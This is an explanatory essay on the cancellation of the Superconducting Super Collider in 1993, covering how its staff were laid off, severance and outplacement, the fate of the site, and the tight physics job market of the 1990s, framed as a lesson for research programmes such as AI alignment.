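# Where physicists went after the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled, and what it suggests for alignment researchers

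## What was the Super Collider, and whose careers depended on it?

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was a particle accelerator that the United States began building in the early 1990s around Waxahachie, Texas, about 25 miles south of Dallas. Its main ring would have run underground for 54 miles (87 kilometres), and it would have been the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after crews had dug about 15 miles of tunnel and the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion. Roughly 2,100 people worked for the organisation building it, and about as many physicists and engineers elsewhere had planned experiments around it. Their later careers are of interest to anyone who funds or staffs specialised research. That includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and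 where programmes also open and close.

The SSC was a project in high-energy physics, also called particle physics, which studies the smallest constituents of matter and the forces between them. By the early 1980s physicists had a theory, the Standard Model, that covered every known force except gravity. In the theory, electromagnetism and the weak force (which governs some kinds of radioactive decay) are a single force at very high energies, but physicists did not know what separates them at lower energies and gives particles their mass. Theorists suspected a field named after Peter Higgs of Edinburgh, which should have a detectable particle, the Higgs boson. Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for this part of the theory, wrote that physicists were "desperate" for the SSC and "stuck" in their progress, as the historian Daniel Kevles recounted in *Good-bye to the SSC*. Physicists found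 the boson in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the SSC's smaller European counterpart at CERN in Geneva.

A collider makes such particles out of energy. It accelerates two beams of protons in opposite directions and steers them into each other, so that the energy of both can create new and heavier particles. Physicists measure this energy in electron volts, one electron volt being the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. Each SSC beam was to reach 20 trillion electron volts (20 TeV), against about 1 TeV at Fermilab in Illinois, then the leading American accelerator. Magnets bend the beams round the ring, and because protons with more energy are harder to bend, raising the energy requires stronger magnets or a bigger ring. The SSC's designers planned for both, with some 10,000 magnets wound from superconducting wire, which carries current without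 resistance when very cold. According to the closing report of the Superconducting Super Collider Laboratory (1994), the protons would have passed through a straight accelerator, then three booster rings that raised them to about 12 billion, 200 billion and 2 trillion electron volts, and finally the main ring for the last tenfold increase. They would have travelled at close to the speed of light in bunches 5 metres apart, so bunches would have crossed about 60 million times a second. The designers chose the spacing so that each crossing would produce about one collision.

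A detector surrounds the point where the beams cross and records the particles that come out. Its inner layers trace the paths of charged particles. A thick middle layer, the calorimeter, stops most particles and measures their energy, and outer chambers detect muons, heavy relatives of the electron that pass through the other layers. The SSC was to have two large detectors, SDC (Solenoidal Detector Collaboration) and GEM (Gammas, Electrons and Muons). Physics Today described the SDC design in 1991 as an octagonal barrel lying on its side, 40 metres long and 23 metres high, at a cost of about $500 million. No university can build a detector this size alone, so SDC and GEM are also the names of collaborations, groups of many institutions that each design and build part of one detector.

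A project on this scale needs theorists, detector physicists and accelerator physicists. Theorists work out mathematically what the collisions ought to show and what a surprise would mean. They eventually need the data, but their daily work takes little equipment. Fred Gilman, the SSC Laboratory's deputy director, was a theorist. Detector physicists, the largest part of the experimental community, design sensors and fast electronics, write software that simulates collisions, and later search enormous amounts of data for rare events. Accelerator physicists work out how to keep the beam's protons tightly bunched, how to pass them from one ring to the next, and how good the magnets have to be. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) mentions a detector physicist, George Yost, who was a former leader of the GEM project, and an accelerator physicist,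 John McGill. Accelerator physics is the speciality most closely tied to the few institutions that build or run large machines.

One accelerator study strongly influenced the project's fate. In 1989 the laboratory's staff used new computing power to simulate protons over very many laps of the main ring, at the low energy at which they would enter it. They found that small flaws in the magnets might throw the protons off course before acceleration began. They recommended widening the magnets' bore from 40 to 50 millimetres and doubling the energy at which protons entered the ring. Outside experts agreed. The two changes added about $1 billion to the estimated cost.

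### Why Congress cancelled it

The Super Collider's estimated cost was $4.4 billion when President Reagan approved the project in January 1987. It rose to $5.9 billion, then $8.3 billion, and by 1993 to about $11 billion, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Part of the last increase came from President Clinton's first budget, which spread construction over three more years, lowering the annual bill but raising the total. Congress had counted on large foreign contributions, but other countries made only modest offers of equipment and materials. By the end, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion. The Physics Today article puts Texas's spending at $409 million, while the General Accounting Office's *Federal Research* (1994) counts only $279 million, plus land and services. Either figure brings the total close to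 the $2 billion usually cited.

Congress voted on the SSC repeatedly, so accounts of it quote different tallies. The House of Representatives voted to end it on 17 June 1992 (232 to 181) and again on 24 June 1993 (280 to 150). Supporters in the Senate revived it after the first vote, and on 30 September 1993 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep it. On 19 October 1993 the House rejected the compromise bill that contained the money, by 282 to 143. AIP's *It's Over* (1993), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics, reported that negotiators from both chambers gave up two days later. Kevles calculated that sitting members opposed the project by 200 to 111, so the newly elected members whom many commentators blamed, who had promised to cut the federal deficit, only widened the margin. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) counted 81 opponents among the 113 newcomers who voted. Kevles put more weight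 on the end of the Cold War, which had removed the old argument that particle physics served national security. Thomas Kirk, who had led the SDC project, doubted that cost was decisive. At a meeting that Raddick reported for the American Physical Society, Kirk pointed out that other big physics projects had doubled in price and survived, and he put much of the blame on bad management.

Physicists were divided too. A 1990 budget law capped federal research spending, so more money for the SSC looked likely to mean less for other research. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied condensed matter (solids and liquids, the physics behind semiconductors), told Congress that high-energy physics already received about ten times as much money per researcher as other fields. J. Robert Schrieffer, another laureate, called himself a "loyal opponent" of the machine. The dispute was about priorities.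 Sherwood Boehlert, the congressman who did most to stop the SSC, called it good science that the country could not afford. The laboratory said in its closing report that nobody had identified a technical obstacle to finishing. It had an interest in saying so, and it admitted that the vacuum inside the beam tube remained an unsolved problem, but the project's critics rarely argued otherwise. The people who lost their jobs were therefore what economists call displaced workers, because they lost them when their employer closed and not because of their own performance.

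### Employees, users and the people who had hoped to join them

Not all SSC physicists worked in Texas, and not all lost their jobs, though popular accounts tend to imply that they did. The published counts range from 150 to 15,000 and measure very different things. Some come from an appendix to a May 1994 report by a government advisory panel on the future of the field, and from a supporters' fact sheet of July 1993. RootsWeb's *Superconducting Super Collider (SSC)*, a local history page, reprints both.

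| Count | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | High-energy physicists at the SSC Laboratory | Physics Today, 1994 |
| 190 | PhD physicists at the SSC Laboratory | Physics Today, 1995 |
| 2,100 | All scientists, engineers, technicians and other staff of the laboratory | Physics Today, 1994 |
| Up to 3,300 | People at the laboratory's sites, including contractors | Superconducting Super Collider Laboratory |
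| About 2,000 | Scientists and engineers in SDC and GEM, worldwide | RootsWeb |
| 2,300 | Users directly involved with the laboratory | Superconducting Super Collider Laboratory |
| 7,000 | Jobs the project had created, by an Energy Department estimate | RootsWeb |
| 15,000 | Jobs across the country that the cancellation would affect | AIP |

The cancellation directly put the SSC Laboratory's employees out of work. The best single figure for their number is 2,100, though any total from 2,000 to 2,300 is believable, depending on the date and on whose employees it includes. Several companies supplied the staff, among them Universities Research Association, which ran the laboratory for the Energy Department, and the contractor EG&G. The laboratory's personnel office complained that it had long lacked a single record of everyone who worked there. Managers had also let almost all temporary workers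 go after the House vote of June 1993.

Only about one in eleven of them was a physicist with a doctorate. The rest were engineers, magnet technicians, safety officers, accountants and buyers. The purchasing department alone had 92 people by the end of 1991, about half the number of physicists. Physics Today counted 150 physicists in one article and 190 in another, without explaining the difference. The most likely reason is that the smaller number leaves out people with doctorates in other branches of physics, whom the laboratory would also have hired because of its superconducting magnets. The 190 figure is the better base for tracking where people went, since the magazine followed that group until the last of them left for a new job in June 1995. The layoffs began within weeks of the cancellation.

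The larger job figures also count tunnelling crews, builders and workers at magnet plants in Louisiana, Texas and Virginia. The 7,000 figure reached print through people campaigning to save the project, and neither it nor the 15,000 figure came with an explanation of how it was calculated. Both give some idea of what the wider economy stood to lose, but almost no information about physicists.

Users were physicists who worked on SSC experiments but were employed by universities or other laboratories. There were about as many users as laboratory employees, but far more of the users were scientists. The laboratory's users' office listed more than 5,000 members and regarded 2,300 as directly involved. That is close to the panel's figure of roughly 2,000 people in SDC and GEM, from more than 200 institutions. The difference may come from the smaller experiments that other groups had proposed.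 Adding users to employees would count some people twice, because laboratory physicists such as Yost also worked in the collaborations.

Most users still had a salary after the vote, but they lost an experiment on which some had spent several years. The laboratory had never made a final commitment to build either detector, because it did not know who would pay. The Harvard Crimson reported in February 1994 that most of the Harvard professors involved had other projects to turn to. However, the university lost about half a million dollars in funding and laid off two engineers.

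"Users kept their jobs" is therefore true of professors, but much less so of people whose salaries came out of project money. Jim Dunlea, for example, had earned his doctorate in 1987 and was a research associate at the University of Rochester. He was paid through Rochester with SSC money for the GEM detector, lived near Fermilab and travelled to Texas every other week. Although he was formally a user with a university post, he depended on the SSC about as much as anyone in Waxahachie did, and he left the field within months. Kevles noted that by 1991, grants and contracts for SSC research worth more than $100 million had gone to 90 universities and institutes. Nobody seems to have counted how many posts like Dunlea's they supported.

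The third group was the graduate students and postdocs (holders of temporary research jobs after the PhD) who had chosen high-energy physics expecting to work on the SSC. They are even harder to count, because they had lost only the prospect of that work. In August 1993 The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology* gave 2001 as the expected completion date. A student who started a doctorate that autumn could have expected to be a postdoc when the first collisions came, with decades of experiments and faculty jobs to follow. The laboratory recorded 585 students in its research programmes over four years, but that total includes summer interns and engineering students on work placements, and excludes everyone training at a university elsewhere.

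These younger physicists received no severance pay when the collider was cancelled, and permanent posts in physics were already scarce. They had the most career years left to lose, but they do not appear in the layoff figures or in counts of what happened to the laboratory's 190 physicists.

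## How were the staff laid off, and what help did they get?

The laboratory's own employees got notice, severance pay and help in looking for work. Congressional negotiators set the broad terms on 21 October 1993, in the two-hour meeting that ended the project. The bill before them had contained $640 million for another year of construction. They kept the sum but allowed the Energy Department to spend it only on an "orderly" shutdown. President Clinton signed the bill a week later. Nobody had a firm estimate of what closing would cost, but department officials told GAO that it might take five years and $1.1 billion.

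For some weeks little happened. Kenneth Hess, an electrical engineer, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Picking Up the Pieces Of the Super Collider* that he had time for an extra hand of bridge at lunch before he went back to archiving drawings. The payroll was still more than $12 million a month, with almost nothing left to build. Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's director, resigned on 5 November, telling friends that he had no experience as a "funeral director". Universities Research Association gave the job of closing the laboratory to John Peoples, who also continued to direct Fermilab. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request*, the department sent the association formal notice of termination on 17 November. Physics Today reported that the laboratory sent layoff notices to nearly 2,000 people between Thanksgiving and Christmas.

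The first official layoffs came on Monday 24 January 1994, 60 days after Thanksgiving. In *Super Collider closing forces scientists to discover new jobs in private sector* (1994), an Associated Press story in Texas A&M University's student newspaper, The Battalion, personnel director Doug Kreitz said that 346 people had received 60-day notices and that two more waves would follow in February and March. Physics Today reported 2,000 notices, probably because almost everyone had a letter saying that their job would end, but only the first 346 had a date.

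Kreitz expected the workforce to fall from 2,250 in October to 963 by the end of March, and thought the true number would be lower because more and more staff were resigning. It was already lower by 15 March, when Joe Barton, the district's congressman, put the workforce at 950 at a congressional hearing. More than half the staff had left within five months of the vote. The rest closed contracts, packed equipment and sorted records for up to another 18 months, and the last physicist left in mid-June 1995.

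The laboratory had moved about 800 employees to Texas. Candy and Will Robinson, a software engineer and an electrical engineer with four children, had each left a job of more than 12 years at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. They now faced losing both incomes at once, though they had saved for the possibility. The Super Collider laboratory's visa office also served about 500 foreign nationals, who could lose permission to work in the country if they lost their jobs.

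### The severance package

Under the law, reprinted in AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993), full-time employees of the contractors, and of subcontractors chosen by the Energy Department, "may receive" up to 90 days' pay, counted from the date of notice, and reasonable relocation expenses. The department had discretion over the rest. In late November it announced 60 days' pay, a "dislocation allowance" of $15,000 and continued life and health insurance. The allowance seems to have replaced individual claims for moving costs. Because everyone got the same amount, it was a larger share of a technician's salary than of a senior physicist's.

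At first the department offered the package only to people who worked at the laboratory's sites. In January it added workers at three companies' magnet plants, and it did not plan to extend the offer further. GAO published the department's estimate for each employer.

| Employer | Eligible employees | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universities Research Association | 1,241 | $37.5 million |
| EG&G | 609 | $18.4 million |
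| Parsons Brinckerhoff/Morrison Knudsen (construction) | 249 | $8.0 million |
| Lockheed and Sverdrup | 81 | $1.8 million |
| General Dynamics, Westinghouse, Babcock and Wilcox (magnet plants) | 415 | $12.3 million |
| Total | 2,595 | $78.0 million |

The package came to about $30,000 a person. If the monthly payroll of $12 million covered 2,100 people, the average employee cost about $5,700 a month, so the package was worth roughly five months' pay.

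Most people who lost work when the collider was cancelled fell outside these terms. The laboratory had 1,278 subcontracts up for termination, but the employees of only seven subcontractors qualified. Part-time staff and university employees, including the two engineers Harvard laid off, did not qualify either. It is unclear whether people who resigned before their layoff date qualified. The law covered those "whose employment is terminated", which on a strict reading excludes anyone who left early for a new job. But the department's March 1994 estimate still counted 2,180 people at the site, nearly the whole October workforce, so the department may have treated early leavers as eligible.

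Severance made up about 14% of the $568 million that the department by then expected the whole shutdown to cost. Closing subcontracts took $173 million, more than twice as much, because cancelled subcontractors could claim for work already done and for their legal and administrative costs. In two cases the department found it cheaper to let the work continue. One $3.1 million contract needed $544,000 to finish and an estimated $632,000 to cancel. Restoring the site was expected to cost $25 million, down from an estimate of $110 million a month earlier, partly because consultants advised letting the tunnel fill with water instead of refilling it. The remaining $292 million covered administration, security, property disposal and closing the scientific work. It presumably included the wages of the staff who stayed to do this, so 14% understates what employees received.

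The department could have afforded more, though it did not know this when it set the terms. It had $735 million, including money left over from the previous year. That seemed too little in November 1993, when officials were talking of costs of $1.1 billion, but by March 1994 the department appeared to have $167 million more than it needed. Paying the full 90 days that the law allowed would have cost roughly $15 million more. Most of the apparent surplus went to the State of Texas, which had claimed $539 million for its investment in the project and settled for $145 million in cash, nearly twice the severance bill, plus land and buildings.

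### The outplacement centre

According to the Superconducting Super Collider Laboratory, its personnel department dropped its internal divisions on the day of the vote and put all its staff on outplacement, which means helping departing employees find other work. Five days later the laboratory sent every employee a memo announcing weekly question-and-answer meetings, a telephone hotline, three job fairs, career management classes, and a bulletin of local and national openings. It also opened a centre with a reference library, desks with computers and telephones, and rooms where visiting companies could interview. A computer service called Infonet, which staff could reach from any machine at the laboratory, carried job postings, leads from colleagues, and advice from the state employment agency.

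Most of this help was standard for a large closure. The people providing it were well placed because they had recruited more than 1,500 employees in four years and knew what each job at the laboratory involved. They were also administering the layoffs, and their own jobs were ending.

It is not known how well the centre worked. The laboratory described the service in April 1994, while many staff were still looking for work, but did not say how many people had been placed. The Energy Department's budget documents don't give a count either, and they list outplacement among the costs of termination without a separate figure. Buck Jordan, who headed the centre, later worked for the Waxahachie Chamber of Commerce. In The Seattle Times' *Physics Project Never Materialized*, published at the end of 1999, he said that many scientists had left vowing never to join a US government project again, though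 this is one person's recollection six years later. A register of who left, when, and for what job would have been easy to keep in 1994 and would have answered most of the questions people now ask about the episode.

### The advice to keep a hundred people

The severance and outplacement plans were based on everyone leaving, but a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argued for keeping a few staff. The panel was advising a committee that the governor of Texas had set up to consider what to do with the site. After a day of site tours and presentations, the panel replied in a letter, summarised in AIP's *National Research Council Panel Makes Recommendations Regarding SSC* (1994), that called the laboratory's skilled people its "most rapidly wasting asset".

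The panel recommended keeping about 100 scientists and engineers, with supporting staff, to look after the equipment and work out what it could be used for. This would cost $20 million to $30 million a year, or 3% to 5% of the $640 million. The panel was thinking mainly of people who understood the superconducting magnets, the refrigeration plant that cooled them, and the computer centre. The United States might need all of these if it joined the LHC, and meanwhile they could serve as a bargaining chip with CERN. The proposal was in effect bridge funding, which holds a team together between projects, for about one employee in twenty. The panel warned that the chance would last only a few months.

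By the time AIP reported the letter, the first layoffs were three days away and notices had been out for weeks. Other employers also wanted the people worth keeping, who had no reason to turn down an offer while a committee considered whether to make them one. On 15 March, Shelton Smith, who chaired the Texas commission overseeing the state's interest in the collider, asked Congress for much the same thing, a team of 125 scientists and engineers, with support staff, until the autumn of 1995. AIP's *Controversy Over Superconducting Super Collider Continues* (1994) describes the reception. Congressman Boehlert suspected the Energy Department of starting a new project on the site with shutdown money, and spoke of "theft of tax money". Martha Krebs, who ran the department's research office, said the department would study the proposals and was not then talking to CERN.

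GAO explained that the department could use its termination funds to collect and evaluate ideas for the site but not to carry any of them out, which made delay more likely. The rule might have allowed the department to pay a small group to maintain equipment and study options, but not to run a new research centre. The department asked for another $180 million for 1995, partly to fund new uses, but officials admitted to GAO that the figure was a "placeholder" with no documents behind it. GAO advised Congress that it would be premature to fund uses that nobody had yet chosen. That was reasonable budgeting advice, but nobody could choose well without the staff, and the department could not justify keeping the staff until someone had chosen. The department appears never to have set up the core group.

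The effect was visible by that summer, when the department began paying outside institutions to study the site. Eight of the laboratory's remaining staff helped researchers from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, who wanted to measure the speed of light in a magnetic field, mostly by working on the magnets. But none of the remaining staff had the expertise to help a team from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory that was studying whether the tunnels could be used for geological research, so a government official gave the team a 15-minute video.

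Written records were a poor substitute for the staff who had left. The Department of Energy's *Management Advisory Report on Universities Research Association's Documentation and Technical Closeout Activities* (1995) describes what the department's inspector general found when auditors examined the records in late 1994. Of 82,932 technical documents in the laboratory's database, 55,928 (67%) lacked the index code needed to find them by subject. The department's central archive in Tennessee had never received 234 of 1,114 finished reports, papers and similar products, about 21%. Managers had discussed a records programme for more than three years without starting one. By October 1994 clerks had dealt with most of the unindexed documents, but the clerks had not written these documents, and the auditors doubted that the indexing would be accurate.

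### What became of the site

The Energy Department had received about 80 proposals for the site by early March 1994, and a Texas panel had looked at about 60, no doubt with much overlap. Some scientists hoped for $2 billion to finish the four smaller accelerators. Other people suggested a magnet factory for CERN, a computing centre or a cancer clinic.

GAO's *Procedures Followed in Awarding Grants to Study Uses of Collider's Assets* (1994) shows that sorting through ideas for reusing the collider's assets took most of a year. In March 1994 the Department of Energy gave Texas $6 million to study four ideas: superconductivity research, high-performance computing, medical use of the linear accelerator, and restoring the prairie. It also invited suggestions from anyone else, received 25, and picked six fields from them. On 1 August it awarded 11 grants totalling $1.3 million, with studies due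 on 31 October. By then most of the people who knew the equipment had been gone for at least seven months.

Outside experts reviewed nine proposals that autumn, presumably the department's six fields and three of the four Texas ideas, since the medical project had its own review. One aim, according to the Texas National Research Laboratory Commission's *Review of project definition studies of possible on-site uses* (1994), was to match good projects with possible funders. The reviewers generally found the ideas beneficial and feasible, but the Department of Energy's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* said the department would not seek money for any of them. The department planned to hold back some equipment until April 1995 in case the proposers found their own funding, but none did.

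The plan for a medical centre lasted longest because it had money. David Pistenmaa, a cancer specialist, had moved to Texas in 1992 to use the collider's linear accelerator for proton therapy, which destroys tumours with beams that stop at a chosen depth, sparing the tissue behind them. The Battalion's *Atom smasher to smash* (1994) reported that he expected the centre to open no earlier than 1997, as the third of its kind in the country. The settlement with Texas set aside $65 million for the centre, if it passed review. The National Research Council panel had already advised against it because of its cost and the site's distance from the region's hospitals.

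The federal money would pay to build the medical centre but not to run it. In April 1995 the Texas House was considering a proposal to halve the state's authority to borrow for the collider, and *Reducing bond authorization for Superconducting Super Collider facility* (House Research Organization, 1995) found no apparent opposition. In late May the legislature refused to pay the centre's operating expenses and ordered the sale of the state's property at the site. The Energy Department's environmental assessment of the centre is also dated May 1995. Legislators wanted to put the $65 million towards the state's collider debt, while Barton argued that it should be returned to Washington.

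George Yost, the former GEM leader, lost his job in April. He told Physics Today that Congress and Texas had thrown away "the most valuable resource, the people". In June, a few days after the last physicist left, trucks began taking away about $2 million worth of furniture, office equipment and portable buildings for a schools programme. By the end of 1999 a refrigeration company was using the magnet building, and a maker of radioactive isotopes for medicine had bought the linear accelerator.

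## Why were there so few physics jobs in 1993?

The physicists who left Waxahachie in 1994 entered a job market that had had too many applicants for years. In March 1992, three months before the House first voted to end the SSC, Physics Today (1992) reported that Clemson University had received 550 applications for one physics post. Amherst College had received 800, though its advertisement was open-ended. Larry Hunter, an Amherst physicist, called the market "awfully bleak". That November, Physics Today's *More Signs of Tight Market in Survey of 1991 Graduates* reported that fewer foreign graduates were getting offers of long-term jobs in the United States.

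The best figures come from *The Physics Job Market* (Kirby and Czujko, 1993), which appeared two months after the SSC vote and covers 1992. American universities awarded 1,346 physics PhDs that year. Nearly half went to foreign citizens, some of whom then left the country, so Kirby and Czujko estimated that at least 1,150 of the new PhDs joined the American job market. They found about 800 openings for PhDs to work in physics.

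| Employer | Openings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 440 | Survey of department chairs, 1991–92 |
| National laboratories | 180 | Survey of research groups, 1991 |
| Industry | 175 | Assumed 5% turnover among 3,500 physicists |

The industry figure is the least reliable. Nobody had surveyed companies, partly because many managers did not know which of their engineers held physics doctorates. If turnover were twice the assumed rate, there would be 175 more openings, but about 180 new PhDs would still be without one.

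### The queue for permanent posts

The gap was about 350 people in a single year, or three in every ten new PhDs who stayed in the country. Many did not feel the shortage immediately, because two-thirds of new PhDs looking for work in the country took a postdoc first, up from 40% in the early 1980s. Universities, laboratories and companies employed more than 2,200 postdocs. Even if those postdocs had taken every opening and no new PhD had applied, finding them all jobs would have taken nearly three years.

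Physicists who miss out one year apply again the next. If the 350 who missed out each year had all stayed on in temporary posts, more than 3,200 postdocs would have been competing for the same 800 openings after three years. But postdocs need funding, and Kirby and Czujko thought the number of postdocs was close to its limit. Once it stopped growing, about 350 physicists a year would have to leave physics research or the country, whether or not Congress cancelled the Super Collider.

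The job market got worse over the next two years. At a March 1995 meeting covered in APS News' *Job Market Grows Bleaker* (1995), Czujko put the 1994 figures at 1,450 new PhDs, about 750 openings and at least 2,800 postdocs. If the same proportion of graduates stayed in the country as in 1992, the yearly gap between those graduates and the openings had widened to nearly 500. The gaps for 1992 to 1994 add up to about 1,250 people, but the number of postdocs grew by only about 600. On these rough figures, at least half of the surplus had already gone elsewhere.

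New PhDs did not get most of the openings. Of the people whom physics research departments hired in 1994, only 27% had finished a PhD within the previous five years, while 22% had earned their doctorates abroad and about a quarter were experienced physicists from industry and the national laboratories. When an established researcher moved to a university, the old employer usually abolished the post instead of hiring a replacement.

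### More physicists, fewer employers hiring

Czujko estimated that yearly openings had fallen from 850 in 1990 to 750. The yearly number of new PhDs had risen by more than 500, or almost 60%, since its low point in 1982. Rising supply therefore contributed more to the job shortage than falling demand.

Almost all of the growth in physics PhDs came from foreign students. The number of American citizens earning them had stayed at around 700 a year, according to Kirby and Czujko. A November 1992 measure allowed Chinese students, the largest foreign group, to apply for permanent residence. Universities had little reason to admit fewer students, because graduate students did much of the research and teaching for low pay, and departments were not harmed if their graduates found no job. Five more universities started physics PhD programmes in 1992–93.

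Meanwhile the main employers were cutting back. The end of the cold war reduced military research, and the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos each retired hundreds of scientists. Growth in physics jobs at the national laboratories slowed from 2.5% a year in the 1980s to about 1% by 1991. A long recession squeezed state and university budgets, and one in six department chairs had a vacancy their university would not let them fill. IBM planned to cut the number of its physicists working in physics by about a third in 1993. AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had been one of the great centres of basic physics, shifted money towards applied research and computer science.

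Physicists from the former Soviet Union added to the competition. PhD-granting departments hired more than 50 of them in three academic years. If those departments had about 225 openings each year, as they did in 1992, Soviet physicists took roughly one in fourteen. That is too few to explain the shortage, although many of those hired were senior, and new PhDs could not easily compete with them.

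Young physicists were angriest about a forecast that the country would face a cumulative shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers. It came from studies begun in the mid-1980s by Peter House, an analyst at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science. The figure covered everyone with a college degree in those subjects, not just PhDs (Mervis, *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*). House's team projected the supply of graduates but did not estimate how many employers would want. When a congressional committee investigated, House said that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never a forecast. But Education Week (1994) reported that he admitted to having boasted in a book about how widely people had accepted its assumptions.

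Universities repeated the forecast. Peter Abbamonte, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, recalled in APS News in 1997 that one university's application form had called the job market for young scientists "excellent" and likely to remain so for years. But the forecast can't explain the surplus of 1992. It became widely known around 1987, and a physics PhD takes at least five years, so most people who graduated by 1992 had enrolled before they could have heard it. American students, its main audience, were not earning more PhDs either. The forecast probably did more to enlarge the classes of the mid-1990s, and those students felt misled, as Abbamonte describes.

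### Why hardly any physicists were unemployed

In spring 1992 AIP found that 1.6% of physicists with doctorates were unemployed, almost the same rate as for all doctorate holders. NSF put the rate for physics and astronomy at 2.3% in 1993. New graduates did much worse. Czujko reported that 12% of the class of 1993 were unemployed around graduation, or about 20% counting those who wanted full-time work but had only part-time jobs and those whose jobs needed lower qualifications than they had.

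The figures are compatible because each year's class is small compared with the whole profession. Twelve percent of about 1,400 graduates is roughly 170 people. The country had more than 31,000 working physics PhDs, so those 170 would raise the overall rate by only half a percentage point.

Unemployment statistics also count anyone with a job as employed, including postdocs and part-time lecturers. *No Ph.D.s Need Apply*, a Newsweek article (Begley, Shackelford and Rogers, 1994), described John Black, who finished a postdoc in chemical physics at Columbia University and applied for close to 60 academic posts. He got one interview and no offers, and went back to the Silicon Valley company he had worked for before the postdoc. Kevin Aylesworth could not find a permanent research post after a postdoc at the Naval Research Laboratory, so he became a technical expert at a Boston law firm. Both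 men count as employed. The time new PhDs took to find permanent jobs is a better sign of the shortage. Of those who found permanent jobs in 1980, 7% had needed more than six months, compared with 22% in 1991.

Physicists could usually find work because leaving the field was already common. Of the 31,400 physics PhDs working in the United States in 1989, 43% worked outside physics. More than half of these 13,400 people were in industry, in product development, engineering, communications and computing. Others taught or did research in neighbouring subjects. The 43% includes both people who had given up on physics and people who preferred their new work, and a physicist designing electronic components might count as an engineer. Kirby and Czujko thought that most of these careers were probably satisfying, but doubted that people had earned physics doctorates to pursue them.

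The share of employed physics PhDs working outside physics rose from 32% in 1973 to 40% in 1977, after an earlier collapse in the job market, and then rose slowly. Between 1973 and 1989 the number of employed physics PhDs grew by 11,500, and about 7,100 of the additional people, or three in five, worked outside physics. Some movement out of physics is unavoidable. The physicist David Goodstein argued that a professor trains roughly 15 PhDs in a career, so if the number of professors stays constant, one of the 15 can replace the professor and the other 14 must do something else. National laboratories and companies can employ some of them in physics, but only a fast-growing profession could employ them all.

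### Boom and bust

The number of physics graduates also rises and falls in long swings, which economists explain partly by the time it takes to train. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman developed models in which students choose a subject based on current salaries and jobs but look for work only years later. *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (Freeman, 1975) applied this approach to physics between 1948 and 1975. Economists call the basic version the cobweb model.

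Suppose 1,000 physicists graduate each year and start on $50,000. The government then spends more on research, and employers raise the starting salary to $60,000. Every $1,000 above the old salary attracts 20 more students, who graduate six years later, and every 100 extra graduates lower the salary by $4,000.

| Years after the rise in spending | Graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $60,000 |
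| 6 | 1,200 | $52,000 |
| 12 | 1,040 | $58,400 |
| 18 | 1,168 | $53,300 |

The students who enrolled when salaries were $60,000 graduate into a market that pays $52,000. The lower pay discourages enrollment, so the next class is small and earns more, which attracts a large class again. Supply and demand would balance at about 1,110 graduates earning $55,600, but enrollment overshoots that point because students respond to the salaries of the class before them. In this example, each swing is 80% as large as the last. If each extra $1,000 in salary attracted 30 more students instead of 20, the swings would grow.

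The model explains why gluts follow shortages, but it has been poor at forecasting. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) quotes a National Research Council panel that found no accurate forecasts of supply and demand for PhD scientists, despite attempts since the 1950s. A likely reason is that demand for physicists depends heavily on government budgets, which can change in much less time than it takes to earn a PhD.

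David Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT, compares the swings to speculative bubbles, in which enthusiasm feeds on itself. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard, calculated, with many caveats, that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. Officials and newspapers repeated the ratio without the caveats. That ratio was true only if you combined engineering with agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. In physics, DeWitt's tables showed the United States ahead by two to one. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships in four years.

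The yearly number of new physics PhDs peaked in 1971. By then the Defense Department had begun to doubt the value of the campus research that supported most physics students, the government had stopped exempting graduate students from the draft, and federal budgets were tightening. That year, 1,053 physicists registered with AIP's placement service for 53 advertised jobs. By 1980 the number of new PhDs had fallen by 47%. It climbed again in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent heavily on military research and politicians worried about Japanese competition. The students who enrolled in those years produced the surplus that Kirby and Czujko counted.

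The second fall was smaller, at 26%. About 1,480 people earned physics PhDs in 1993–94, and AIP counted 1,095 in 2002, the eighth straight year of decline. In 1998, the *Status Report on Physics* from the American Physical Society (APS) predicted a total below 1,100 by 2002, which was almost exactly right. APS had an easier task than NSF because it only needed to count students who had already enrolled.

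First-year graduate enrolment in physics began falling before the SSC was cancelled. It dropped 8% in 1992–93, the first drop in 15 years, mainly because a few large departments admitted far fewer students. Cornell soon planned to take 19 instead of its usual 40. The cobweb model assumes that only students' choices change enrolment, but these deliberate cuts had the same delayed effect. The smaller classes graduated into a much better job market, which *The Physics Job Market* (Kirby and Czujko, 2001) attributed to the strong economy and the growth of high-tech industry.

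People who earned physics PhDs at the bottom of the cycle were more likely to work in industry than those who graduated just before or after them. *The Current Employment Situation for Graduate Degree Recipients by Discipline* (Mulvey, 2009) reports that 54% of the 1991 to 1995 graduates worked in industry in 2001, compared with 41% of the five classes before them and 46% of the five after. The comparison with the later classes is less reliable because some of those graduates were still postdocs and would have moved later.

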